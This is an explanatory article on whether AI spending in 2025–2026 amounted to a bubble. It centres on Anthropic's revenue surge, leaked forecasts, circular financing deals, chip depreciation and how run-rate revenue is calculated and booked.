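# Anthropic's Revenue Surge in Early 2026 and the Debate over an AI Bubble

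## Why people feared an AI bubble in late 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was selling at a pace of about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 and $19 billion a year by early March 2026. In Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that this growth had confounded sceptics who had doubted the previous fall that AI companies could sell enough to justify the money going into data centers.

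OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main rival, was the bigger business in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $13 billion in August 2025. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Both companies sell fixed-price subscriptions and also charge usage-based fees to businesses that connect their own software to the models.

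AI developers get much of their computing power from far larger firms known as hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. These firms build data centers and fill them with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia is the leading supplier. The hyperscalers rent out some of this capacity and use the rest themselves. They have to pay for a data center well before it earns anything, so much of their spending in 2025 was a bet on future sales.

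### Three claims in one word

"Bubble" has no agreed definition, and the Nobel laureate Eugene Fama has even denied that bubbles exist (Exponential View, 2025). Azeem Azhar, the analyst behind that newsletter, uses a practical test. He calls something a bubble if share values fall by half from their peak and stay down for at least five years, and the rate of investment also halves. This test can identify a bubble only in hindsight.

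People who spoke of an AI bubble in 2025 were usually making one or more of three claims. The demand claim is that customers will not pay enough for AI services. The overbuilding claim is that companies are building more infrastructure than customers will pay for. The share-price claim is that investors are paying more for stock than future profits can justify. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) sorts the risks in a similar way. Financial bubbles and construction gluts can occur separately, but it observes that they typically go together.

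Railroads are the usual example of overbuilding in a technology that people badly wanted. In *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky told the journalist Derek Thompson that owners eventually abandoned roughly half the track miles built in the peak years of the mid-19th century. Yet in 1900 railroads accounted for about 62% of the value of the US stock index. Kedrosky thinks that AI infrastructure is a bubble and that AI is an incredibly important technology, and he sees no tension between the two views.

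In the dot-com crash, share prices fell while customers kept buying. At the peak, the Nasdaq stock index stood at about 72 times its companies' yearly profits, according to Exponential View. Amazon's revenue grew from $2.76 billion in 2000 to $3.12 billion in 2001, but no company could have grown fast enough to justify the prices investors had paid. Railroad shares cost only about 20 times profits during the railroad bubbles, so a glut can also occur without very high valuations.

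Weak demand could also occur on its own. If AI services sold badly, a hyperscaler could use some of its data centers for ordinary cloud computing or its own advertising systems, and shares would not be overpriced if their price already allowed for poor sales. The demand claim concerns how much customers pay for AI, not how much they use it. Krugman (2025) points out in *Technology Bubbles* that a technology can transform an economy without bringing profits to the businesses at its cutting edge. EconoFact describes one way this might happen with AI: the models become a standardized commodity, their makers struggle to earn a return, and the gains go to the companies that apply them.

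The share-price claim is the hardest of the three to settle in advance, because a valuation multiplies several guesses together. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, an AI company that will generate $100 of value in five years is worth about $62 today at a discount rate of 10% ($100 divided by 1.1 five times). The discount rate is the yearly return an investor demands for waiting and for risk. A second case assumes only $50 of value, a ten-year wait, and twice the risk, which raises the rate to 20%. Neither set of guesses was obviously unreasonable in 2025, but the second makes the company worth only about $8.

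### The spending and the mood

By October 2025, industry leaders were themselves talking about a bubble. *Why AI Is Not a Bubble* (Thompson, 2025) quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, describing "an industrial bubble" and reports similar remarks by Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board. When the Federal Reserve (2025) asked market contacts that fall what most threatened US financial stability, a sharp drop in asset prices, possibly after sentiment about AI turned, was among the most frequent answers.

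Lee and Thompson (2025) listed the arguments for a bubble that November in *Six reasons to think there’s an AI bubble*, along with their own doubts about each. They began with the amount of money being spent. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle had $106 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) in one quarter, a pace of more than $420 billion a year, or almost 1.4% of US gross domestic product. Some of this spending was unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, though Amazon's chief executive had said the year before that AI accounted for "the vast majority" of the company's recent capital expenditure.

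Exponential View counted only data center spending in the United States and estimated the AI buildout at about 0.9% of GDP. That was close to the telecom boom's peak of about 1% in the late 1990s and far below railroad spending, which reached about 4% in 1872.

The spending looked alarming because customers seemed to be paying so little for AI. In *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop*, Thompson (2025) compared about $400 billion of infrastructure spending that year with the $12 billion a year that American consumers spent on AI services, a figure that excludes business spending. Headlines about an MIT study that July said that 95% of organizations investing in generative AI were getting "zero return," and tech stocks briefly plunged, although Sources' *No one knows how the AI bubble will pop* calls the study more nuanced than the headlines. Lee and Thompson also cited an experiment by the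 research group METR in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

Startup valuations also raised fears of a bubble. Thinking Machines, led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation before it had released a product, and declined to tell investors what it was working on. In October it released a programming interface called Tinker, and within days Murati was reportedly in talks to raise another $5 billion at a $50 billion valuation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there was "obviously a bubble in the private markets." He may have been right, but that supports the claim about share prices in only one part of the industry and has little bearing on whether the data centers would find users.

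### Circular financing

Another worry was circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Lee and Thompson explained it with an example about lemonade. Tim lends Derek $10, and Derek spends it on Tim's lemonade. Tim can report a $10 sale, but if Derek then disappears, Tim has only gotten his own money back. If Derek likes the lemonade and keeps buying it with his own money, the loan was a good bet.

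A deal between Nvidia and OpenAI made the idea famous. On September 22, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of data centers running on Nvidia's systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt came into service. The next day OpenAI named five new sites that Oracle would build, in a partnership reportedly worth more than $300 billion. The industry analyst Dylan Patel called the circular arrangement an "infinite money glitch."

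Investors had seen a similar arrangement in the telecom boom. Thompson's October essay, citing Azhar, recounts that the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent billions to new network operators, which used the loans to buy the two companies' equipment. Lucent and Nortel booked the sales as revenue immediately. But the operators had built their networks before they had paying customers, and when they defaulted, the revenue disappeared. Nvidia was proposing to buy shares in OpenAI rather than lend it money, so if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would be left with a bad investment instead of an unpaid debt. The deal would still make Nvidia's sales look stronger in a similar way.

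People also feared that trouble at OpenAI could spread to other companies. Within a few months, OpenAI had announced deals with Nvidia, Oracle, and the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom, and each partner's market value had jumped by tens of billions of dollars on the day its deal was announced. Trouble at OpenAI could presumably erase those gains.

Nvidia and OpenAI never completed their deal in the form they had announced. It was still unsigned in December 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had warned in a quarterly filing that there was "no assurance" of any investment going ahead on the expected terms. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, told reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*, 2026). By late February, the companies had replaced the plan with a $30 billion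 purchase of OpenAI shares (eWeek, *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet*, 2026). Nvidia would still be investing in a company that bought its chips, but with less than a third of the original sum.

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve described "circular financing" in its stability report, which 樊 (2026) summarized in *美联储重磅报告* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Chip designers often guarantee the resale value of GPUs that AI companies pledge as collateral for loans, and they often own shares in the same companies. In a downturn, the chip designers could therefore lose much more than their balance sheets show.

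Money that passes from a supplier to an AI company and back inflates the supplier's sales, but it does not by itself inflate what an AI company such as Anthropic collects from its own customers.

### Debts out of view and chips that age

Critics also suspected that the hyperscalers' accounts understated the cost of the buildout. One complaint was about special purpose vehicles, separate entities that a tech company sets up with outside investors to build a data center and buy its chips. The spending then appears on the vehicle's books rather than the company's. Meta reportedly sought about $29 billion from private credit firms in this way in the summer of 2025. The risk moves to those firms' investors, including pension funds and insurers. Lee and Thompson were not convinced that anyone meant to mislead, since the same companies boasted about their infrastructure spending on earnings calls.

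Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Federal Reserve counted over $1 trillion in leases that seven big technology companies had signed but not yet begun. It also counted $2 trillion or more in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. These are maximum sums, not discounted for the years before they fall due, so they can't simply be added to debt. But they do support the critics' claim in 2025 that the balance sheets showed only part of what the companies had promised to pay.

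The dispute over depreciation is about how long AI chips stay useful. A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them. Chips bought for $30 billion reduce profit by $5 billion a year if spread over six years, or $10 billion a year over three. The hyperscalers were assuming five or six years, while Nvidia was releasing better chips at least every few years. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 crash, alleged that the long schedules would inflate the industry's profits by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nolan (2025) reported in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs* that Burry also estimated the overstatement of earnings at individual companies, with figures as high as 27% for Oracle and 21% for Meta.

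Lee and Thompson responded with the example of the A100, an Nvidia chip that helped train OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022. The first units went on sale in 2020, and the big cloud companies were still renting out A100s five years later. This is decent evidence that a chip does not become worthless when a better one appears. But the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, whom they quoted, tied the demand for A100s to "a compute-constrained world," a condition that people who claim overbuilding dispute. In a glut, owners would probably retire their oldest chips first. A chip can also stay in use but rent for much less than its owner expected.

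### Oracle, and the companies that could afford it

A bubble does the most damage when it is funded with debt. The hyperscalers were less exposed to this risk in 2025 because Google, Microsoft and Meta could fund most of their building from profits, which the railroad and telecom startups could not. However, Exponential View reports that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose from 44% of their operating cash flow in 2021 to 68% in 2024. Rich companies can also survive a mistake that would bankrupt a startup, but their wealth is no evidence that they are building the right amount.

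Oracle was the exception, and its debt worried people. It had recently borrowed $18 billion for data centers, which took its debt above $100 billion. Morgan Stanley analysts expected the total, including leases, to reach about $300 billion by 2028. Oracle had $455 billion in contracted future revenue, but much of it depended on OpenAI. Michael Cembalest of JP Morgan said that OpenAI had promised Oracle $60 billion a year, "an amount of money OpenAI doesn't earn yet," for facilities that Oracle had not yet built.

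Oracle's margins were also thin. In one quarter it reportedly made $125 million on $900 million of revenue from renting out Nvidia-powered data centers, a margin of 14%, compared with gross margins of around 70% on its established services. If a few customers renegotiated their contracts, the business could lose money. Oracle's safety therefore depended on whether OpenAI and similar customers could bring in enough revenue, which made this worry part of the broader one about demand.

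### Six dollars of investment for each dollar of sales

The most-quoted number of the fall was Azhar's ratio of data center investment to generative AI revenue, which was about six. Exponential View expected companies worldwide to put about $370 billion into data centers in 2025 and generative AI to bring in about $60 billion. Thompson's October essay used $400 billion for investment and got a ratio between six and seven. The ratio was just under four for telecoms in the late 1990s and about two for American railroads in 1872.

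The ratio measures how far construction spending has run ahead of sales in the same year. It doesn't estimate losses. A company building its first factory, for example, has an infinite ratio because it has no sales yet.

Both figures in the ratio are also debatable. The $370 billion covers all data centers, including those that do no generative AI. The $60 billion leaves out indirect gains, such as the 3–5% rise in conversions that Meta credited to AI on its platforms. Morgan Stanley estimated 2025 revenue at $153 billion, which would lower the ratio to about 2.4, close to the railroads' ratio.

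The short useful life of GPUs, however, makes AI spending look riskier than spending on railroads or fiber. Railroad track lasts for decades, and fiber from the 1990s still carries traffic, but Azhar estimates that a GPU is useful for the most demanding work for perhaps three years. How much this matters depends on the share of the money that goes into chips, and estimates differ widely. Exponential View estimates that about a third of hyperscaler capital expenditure goes into short-lived assets, while Kedrosky told Thompson that GPUs make up about 60% of the cost of a data center for the biggest companies.

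The depreciation dispute could by itself decide whether the 2025 buildout looked affordable. As a rough calculation, suppose a third of the $370 billion buys chips that last five years, and the rest buys buildings and power equipment that last 25. The yearly cost of wear and aging is then about $35 billion. If chips take 60% of the money and last only three years, it is about $80 billion. Revenue of $60 billion would cover the lower figure but not the higher one, and it would also have to cover electricity, staff and the following year's chips.

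The ratio's biggest omission is growth. By Exponential View's figures, railroad revenue was growing 22% a year before the 1873 crash and telecom revenue about 16%, while generative AI revenue was doubling every year. If investment had stayed level, telecom companies starting from a ratio of four would have needed about nine years for revenue to match yearly investment. AI companies starting from six would need less than three. But Azhar expected investment to rise to $800 billion a year by 2030. He also estimated, on cautious assumptions, that AI revenue would be $100 billion in 2026, only about a quarter of that year's spending.

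Azhar did not conclude that AI was a bubble, because the ratio was one of five gauges and at least three had to turn red. By November 2025 only this one had, partly because Azhar had switched from forecasts to actual figures for the previous twelve months. The Nasdaq was also trading at about 32 times profits, less than half the multiple at its dot-com peak. EconoFact instead divided share prices by average profits over ten years and found the US market close to its dot-com peak. The two results are compatible if profits have risen quickly, since a ten-year average then lags behind what companies now earn. Which measure to trust depends on whether the recent profits last.

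Growth was therefore the most vulnerable point in the sceptics' case, and the one that new figures could test soonest. In March 2026, Thompson recalled having been "very certain" that AI was a bubble because he thought spending was rising faster than revenue could possibly match.

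## The 2026 forecasts and the argument made from them in March

Anthropic expected its revenue to more than triple in 2026, and OpenAI expected its own to more than double. Both sides of the bubble debate could test their views against these forecasts. If the companies fell well short, those who thought spending had outrun demand would look right.

### What the companies expected

The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* gives Anthropic's forecast year by year, and an earlier Decoder article gives OpenAI's. Both relay reporting by The Information, a technology news site.

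| Year | Anthropic revenue | Growth | OpenAI revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.7 billion | | $13 billion | |
| 2026 | $15.2 billion | 223% | $30 billion | 131% |
| 2027 | $38.9 billion | 156% | $60 billion | 100% |
| 2028 | $70 billion | 80% | about $100 billion | about 67% |

These numbers were leaked, not published by the companies. Lee attributes OpenAI's forecast to an internal document, and Fortune (2025) also drew on financial documents when it reported that OpenAI expected $13 billion in sales for 2025. The Information's *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow in 2028* attributes Anthropic's forecast to a person with knowledge of the company's finances. These were Anthropic's "most optimistic" projections, and the company had raised them by roughly 13% to 28% that summer. Sceptics therefore had some reason to discount them, although a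 company's most optimistic forecast is also harder to beat than a cautious one.

The figure for 2025 was close to what Anthropic later reported. The company's filing for its initial public offering (IPO) showed revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for the year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026).

The two companies were counting on different customers. OpenAI expected about $20 billion of its forecast $30 billion to come from ChatGPT. Anthropic expected to earn most of its money from businesses that use its models through an application programming interface (API). A good year for Anthropic would therefore be only weak evidence that OpenAI's forecast was sound.

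Past growth rates supported the sceptics. You and Bye observe that tech companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, and both companies were forecasting more than that for 2026. The forecasts for later years looked even more unusual. OpenAI planned to go from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales in about three years. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* describes a search by the research group Epoch AI, which found only seven US companies in the past half century that had done so within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten.

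The companies' own growth histories supported the opposite conclusion. Epoch AI fitted growth curves to each company's annualized revenue, starting from the point where it first reported $1 billion. OpenAI had been growing about 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, with weak evidence that Anthropic had slowed to about sevenfold after July 2025. Anthropic forecast slightly more than threefold growth in 2026, which would already be a sharp slowdown. Epoch AI agreed that growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger, because of competition, price changes and the limits of the market.

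The disagreement was largely about what to compare the two companies with. The forecasts looked extreme compared with other large companies but cautious compared with the same two companies a year earlier. In late 2025, neither comparison was obviously better.

### Annual revenue and the year-end pace

Anthropic also had targets for its run-rate revenue, separate from the forecasts above. In October 2025 The Japan Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the company was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion in 2026 in its base case and as much as $26 billion in its best case. Its run rate at the time was approaching $7 billion, and its goal for the end of 2025 was $9 billion.

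These targets are for the pace of revenue at the end of 2026. A growing company's revenue for the whole year is always smaller than its year-end pace because it includes the slower early months.

The two sets of numbers are reasonably consistent. If annualized revenue started the year at $9 billion and grew by the same percentage every month, Anthropic would take in about $14 billion over the year with a year-end rate of $20 billion, or about $16 billion with a year-end rate of $26 billion. The $15.2 billion forecast lies between the two, somewhat nearer the best case.

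In January 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic had raised its revenue forecasts to as much as $18 billion for 2026, about a fifth more than before, and to $55 billion for 2027, up from $38.9 billion. Reuters covered the report on January 27 but could not immediately verify it (Dey, *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports*). Anthropic's costs were rising even faster than its revenue, and the company now expected to become cash-flow positive in 2028, a year later than before.

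Wang reported in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* that by August 2026 Anthropic was projecting revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028. The 2028 forecast reported in November 2025 was $70 billion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had an interest in a high forecast, but the size of the increase also suggests that it had little idea in 2025 how fast it would grow.

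### Lee's argument, step by step

Lee published his argument on March 16, 2026. He used the forecast of about $15 billion from the previous fall, which was the one that sceptics had doubted, and not the higher one from January. In Understanding AI, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from $13 billion to $30 billion in 2026, and Anthropic expected to go from $4.7 billion to more than $15 billion. Sceptics did not believe that companies this large could grow so quickly.
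2. Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, and to $19 billion a few weeks later.
3. If customers merely keep spending at that rate, Anthropic will easily pass $15 billion for 2026. If their spending keeps rising, it will take in far more.
4. Other AI companies have not grown as fast as Anthropic, but demand for AI services has been healthy across the industry.
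5. So it still does not look like there is an AI bubble.

The figures in the second step have decent support. Anthropic announced the $14 billion figure when it raised $30 billion from investors in February. Lee took the $19 billion from a Bloomberg report. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) gave the same figure in April, and by then the pace had passed $30 billion. Lee pointed out that Anthropic had not earned $19 billion.

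The third step is the best part of the argument because Lee's calculation works even if Anthropic's growth stops completely in early March. Most cases for a fast-growing company depend on the growth continuing.

More of the argument depends on the fourth step than its brevity suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic had together forecast $27.5 billion of additional revenue for 2026, and $17 billion of that was OpenAI's. You and Bye put the two companies' combined pace at $30 billion at the start of 2026. Subtracting Anthropic's $9 billion leaves OpenAI with about $21 billion, so OpenAI would fall far short of its own $30 billion target if its pace stayed flat. The sceptics had doubted both companies, and by mid-March the flat-pace calculation had addressed their doubts only about Anthropic, the smaller of the two.

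### A year with no more growth

A rough month-by-month estimate of Anthropic's revenue supports Lee's third step. The announced figures fit an average annualized pace of about $11 billion in January and $15 billion in February. Dividing each by 12 gives about $0.9 billion for January and $1.25 billion for February, or roughly $2.2 billion for the two months. If the pace then stayed at $19 billion from March to December, those ten months would add $1.58 billion each, or $15.8 billion, for a total of about $18 billion for the year.

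That is $2.8 billion more than the fall forecast of $15.2 billion. Revenue for the year would have fallen short of that forecast only if customers had cut their spending substantially, and a later cut would have had to be deeper. The table assumes that the pace holds at $19 billion until the drop and then stays at the lower level.

| When spending drops | Pace below which 2026 revenue misses $15.2 billion | Fall from $19 billion |
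|---|---|---|
| Start of March | $15.6 billion | 18% |
| Start of July | $13.4 billion | 30% |
| Start of October | $7.8 billion | 59% |

A gradual decline is perhaps more realistic than a sudden drop. If the pace had fallen steadily from the beginning of March, it would have had to be down about 35%, to about $12.3 billion, by the end of December.

Declines of this size were possible. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based fees, and customers who pay this way can spend less without canceling. Two months of very fast growth were also little evidence of how long new customers would stay. But a sceptic who still expected Anthropic to miss $15.2 billion now had to predict that its sales would shrink, whereas in the fall a sceptic only had to predict that they would grow more slowly than the company hoped.

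The margin depends on which forecast is used. If revenue had stayed flat for the rest of the year, Anthropic would only have roughly matched January's forecast of "as much as $18 billion," so it would have needed some further growth to be safe. Lee's choice of forecast was fair, since the question was whether the previous fall's doubts had been justified. But it would be wrong to conclude that by early March Anthropic had comfortably secured all the revenue it was then planning for.

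The $18 billion estimate is probably a little low, even if its other assumptions are right. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Anthropic calculates the usage part of its run rate from the previous 28 days of fees. The $19 billion figure from early March therefore mostly reflects February sales, but the estimate assumes a pace of only $15 billion for that month.

Revenue kept growing. The estimate implies first-quarter revenue of about $3.8 billion, while the research firm Sacra reports that the figure in Anthropic's S-1, its IPO registration statement, is $4.7 billion. By the end of September the company had reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the year, more than twice the full-year forecast that sceptics had doubted.

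### From strong sales to no bubble

The fifth step follows from the other four only with further assumptions. Lee's evidence bears directly on the demand claim. The sceptics' most specific claim about demand, that Anthropic could not triple its revenue in a year, was very probably wrong by March. It was still an open question whether customers would keep paying and whether they were paying more than the services cost to provide.

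None of the steps involves share prices. The February fundraising valued Anthropic at $380 billion, about 27 times its annualized revenue at the time. Investors who pay that much are counting on years of growth. If annualized revenue had stayed at $19 billion through 2026 and 2027, Anthropic would have beaten its fall forecast for 2026, and Lee's third step would have been correct. But revenue in 2027 would have been less than half of the $38.9 billion in the fall forecast and about a third of the $55 billion in the January one. The valuation would almost certainly have collapsed. So even if the sceptics were wrong about demand, the people worried about share prices could have been right.

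The April Axios article opens with "I have no clue if there's an AI bubble," even though it found no other company, in any industry or era, that had grown so quickly from such a large base without relying on acquisitions. Google, by comparison, took three years to go from about $400 million to $6 billion.

The argument also doesn't directly address the claim that companies have built too many data centers. That depends on both revenue and how much they have built, and Lee's argument includes a figure only for revenue. His evidence is indirectly relevant, because weak demand was one of the most likely causes of a glut. A jump in sales would have made a glut less likely if investment plans had stayed fixed, but companies may respond to strong sales by building more. Lee and Thompson had also discussed the circular deals, Oracle's debts and the short life of AI chips in November, and none of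 these had changed since Anthropic's sales took off.

### Thompson drops an assumption

Two days after Lee's article, Thompson announced that he had changed his mind. His earlier view followed the economist Carlota Perez, who argues that major technologies tend to go through a bubble before they bring broad growth. Investors pour money in, companies that cannot coordinate with one another build too much, and the bubble bursts. Businesses then spend years learning to use what is left. Thompson had concluded from this that spending on a new technology always runs ahead of the revenue it brings in. He dropped this assumption, and in March he wrote that AI looked like "a rare exception," in which a historic surge of spending had coincided with a similarly historic surge of revenue.

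He credited the change to the agents that Anthropic and OpenAI released in late 2025, which can work through long projects with little supervision. As evidence, he cited the doubling of Anthropic's revenue in two months, reports that OpenAI was adding $1 billion of annualized revenue every week, and a statement by the payments company Stripe that AI companies were growing faster than any earlier generation it had seen.

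The OpenAI figure looks too high. If OpenAI began the year at about $21 billion, the pace of about $25 billion that Axios reported in April works out to an increase of around $300 million a week. Stripe's observation is useful because it covers many companies, but it describes their growth rates and not how much money was involved. Anthropic's growth is the strongest evidence of the three, and Lee had already used it.

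Thompson wrote that his confidence in the bubble story had weakened, but he did not adopt the opposite view. He wrote that anyone who felt extremely sure how things would turn out might be "crazy," and he gave much of the article to Kedrosky, who remained certain that AI was a bubble.

How much the dropped assumption matters depends on whether one compares growth rates or dollars. Thompson cited a forecast that private companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026, and he had put infrastructure spending in 2025 at about $400 billion. The two totals may not cover exactly the same things, but they suggest an increase of around 75% in a year. Anthropic's sales had grown by more than that in two months, so in growth rates, revenue was easily keeping up.

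In dollars, the gap between spending and revenue was still widening. Spending was on course to rise by roughly $300 billion in 2026, more than ten times the additional revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI had forecast between them. Even three times that additional revenue would have equaled little more than a quarter of the increase in spending. Data centers earn money over several years, so revenue did not have to match spending in 2026. But revenue would have to keep growing faster than spending for years to close the gap, and in March 2026 there were only a few months of evidence that it could.

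## How run-rate revenue is calculated

The $9 billion and $19 billion in Lee's argument are run rates, which Anthropic calculates from about a month of sales. It multiplies what usage-based customers spent over the last 28 days by 13, multiplies its monthly subscription fees by 12, and adds the two results. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews reported this formula in May 2026, citing an unnamed person, and the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the passage. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the second amendment to Anthropic's S-1, which uses the same formula.

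Suppose a company bills its usage-based customers $10 million, $11 million, $12 million and $13 million over four weeks. It has 500,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month.

| | Raw sales | Multiplier | Annualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage fees, last 28 days | $46 million | 13 | $598 million |
| Subscription fees, one month | $10 million | 12 | $120 million |
| Run-rate revenue | | | $718 million |

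The company could announce a run rate of "more than $700 million" based on $56 million in sales over 28 days. The multipliers are reasonable, since 13 periods of 28 days make 364 days. Unlike a calendar month, a 28-day window always contains four of each weekday, so the number of weekends does not affect the result.

### Why the run rate exceeds the past year's revenue

A growing company's revenue over the past year is lower than its run rate because sales were lower in the earlier months, and the gap is larger when sales have grown faster.

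Let S be sales in the latest month, and suppose sales have grown by the same fraction g every month. Sales were S/(1 + g) one month earlier, S/(1 + g)² two months earlier, and so on back to S/(1 + g)¹¹. The run rate is about 12 × S. Dividing it by the sum of the twelve months cancels S:

Run rate ÷ last twelve months' revenue = 12 ÷ [1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)² + … + 1/(1 + g)¹¹]

At 10% monthly growth, the sum in the brackets is about 7.5, so the run rate is 1.6 times the past year's revenue. At 33%, the sum is 3.9 and the run rate is 3.1 times that revenue. The table shows this calculation for a company that sold $100 in its latest month and therefore has a run rate of $1,200.

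| Monthly growth | Sales 11 months earlier | Last twelve months' revenue | Run rate ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | $319 | $2,287 | 0.5 |
| 0% | $100 | $1,200 | 1.0 |
| 10% | $35 | $750 | 1.6 |
| 20% | $13 | $533 | 2.3 |
| 33% | $4 | $390 | 3.1 |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew by an average of about 33% a month between the end of 2025 and the end of July 2026, when it reportedly reached $65 billion, according to You and Bye. Twelve months of growth at that rate would make run-rate revenue about 3.1 times the revenue of the previous twelve months. Anthropic had not grown that fast for a full year, so its ratio in July was probably somewhat below 3.1. At the end of 2025 the ratio was about two, since run-rate revenue was $9 billion and reported revenue for the year was just under $4.6 billion.

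The run rate does not necessarily overstate future revenue. If sales stay level, the company will bring in that amount over the next twelve months. If they keep growing by 10% a month, it will bring in almost twice as much.

The first row of the table shows that if sales were shrinking by 10% a month, the run rate would be only about half of the past year's revenue. If a bubble burst and sales fell, the drop would therefore show up in the run rate long before it was obvious in annual revenue, provided that the company kept publishing the run rate.

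### Heavy months, holidays and banned customers

This calculation assumes that the last 28 days were typical. If they were not, Anthropic's formula multiplies the error by 13. In May 2026 an AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to limit its employees' use. In another post, Willison (2026) calculated that a month like that would add $6 billion to an annualized figure, about an eighth of the $47 billion pace that Anthropic announced in May. The story is anonymous and second-hand, and it's unclear whether the spending fell within the 28 days behind any published figure. But if the amount is right, one customer's mistake could noticeably change the company's run rate.

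Such a burst drops out of the calculation after 28 days. But Anthropic has usually chosen when to publish its run rate, often in a fundraising announcement, so it could in principle wait for a good month. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* makes the related point that a run rate "flatters the most recent, fastest month." The S-1 figure is less open to this suspicion because, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic had already named October 31 as the date for it while the amount was still blank.

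Holidays can make the figure too low and exaggerate the growth that follows. This could have affected the $9 billion figure for the end of 2025, because many offices close in late December. If customers used Claude a fifth less than normal on ten of the 28 days, total usage would have been about 7% below normal, and the run rate without the holiday dip would have been closer to $9.7 billion. The increase to $19 billion would then be slightly less than a doubling instead of slightly more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also mentions claims that usage dips in the third quarter.

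Another problem is that multiplying by 13 treats committed and uncommitted spending alike, and much of the usage is not under contract. Journalists often call Anthropic's figure annual recurring revenue, or ARR, a term traditionally used for software subscriptions. A customer with a yearly subscription has agreed to keep paying, but one who pays by usage may be free to stop at any time. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who listed the share of usage under contractual commitment among the things investors would want to know, before the S-1 became public.

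Anthropic also counts sales to customers who it later finds have broken its usage policies. It estimates that these customers account for 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue. It makes sense to include these sales in past revenue, but annualizing them assumes that the customers will stay. Anthropic would presumably lose most of these sales if it caught every violation. At the $81 billion pace it reported for October 31, that share would be roughly $4 billion to $6 billion a year.

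Anthropic acknowledges several of these problems in the filing. According to Ehsan, it warns that run-rate revenue is not a substitute for revenue under US accounting rules (GAAP), is not a forecast and has not been independently verified. It mentions both holidays and policy violators, and it says that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Companies list many risks in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about slower growth is weak evidence that a slowdown is close. The lack of verification is a more definite limitation. The GAAP accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are also unaudited, but they follow common rules, whereas Anthropic chose the run-rate formula itself.

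### Gross and net booking

The formula starts from sales, and companies can disagree about how much of a sale to count as their own when another company handles it. Businesses can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through cloud marketplaces, whose owners keep part of the price. Amazon and Google both run such marketplaces and own stakes in Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces.

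Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a marketplace and the cloud provider keeps $15, an invented share. Anthropic could record the sale in two ways:

| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $85 |
| Cloud provider's share, recorded as an expense | $15 | $0 |
| Left to cover Anthropic's other costs | $85 | $85 |

Anthropic uses gross booking. It records the full $100 and lists the provider's share under sales and marketing costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, citing The Information. This doesn't change the profit in dollars, but it makes revenue look larger and the profit margin look smaller, because the same profit is divided by a larger number.

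US accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company is the "principal" in the sale and which is the agent. The accounting professor Francine McKenna explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the principal is the company that controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal and the cloud providers its distribution channels. When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, however, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal. McKenna said two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

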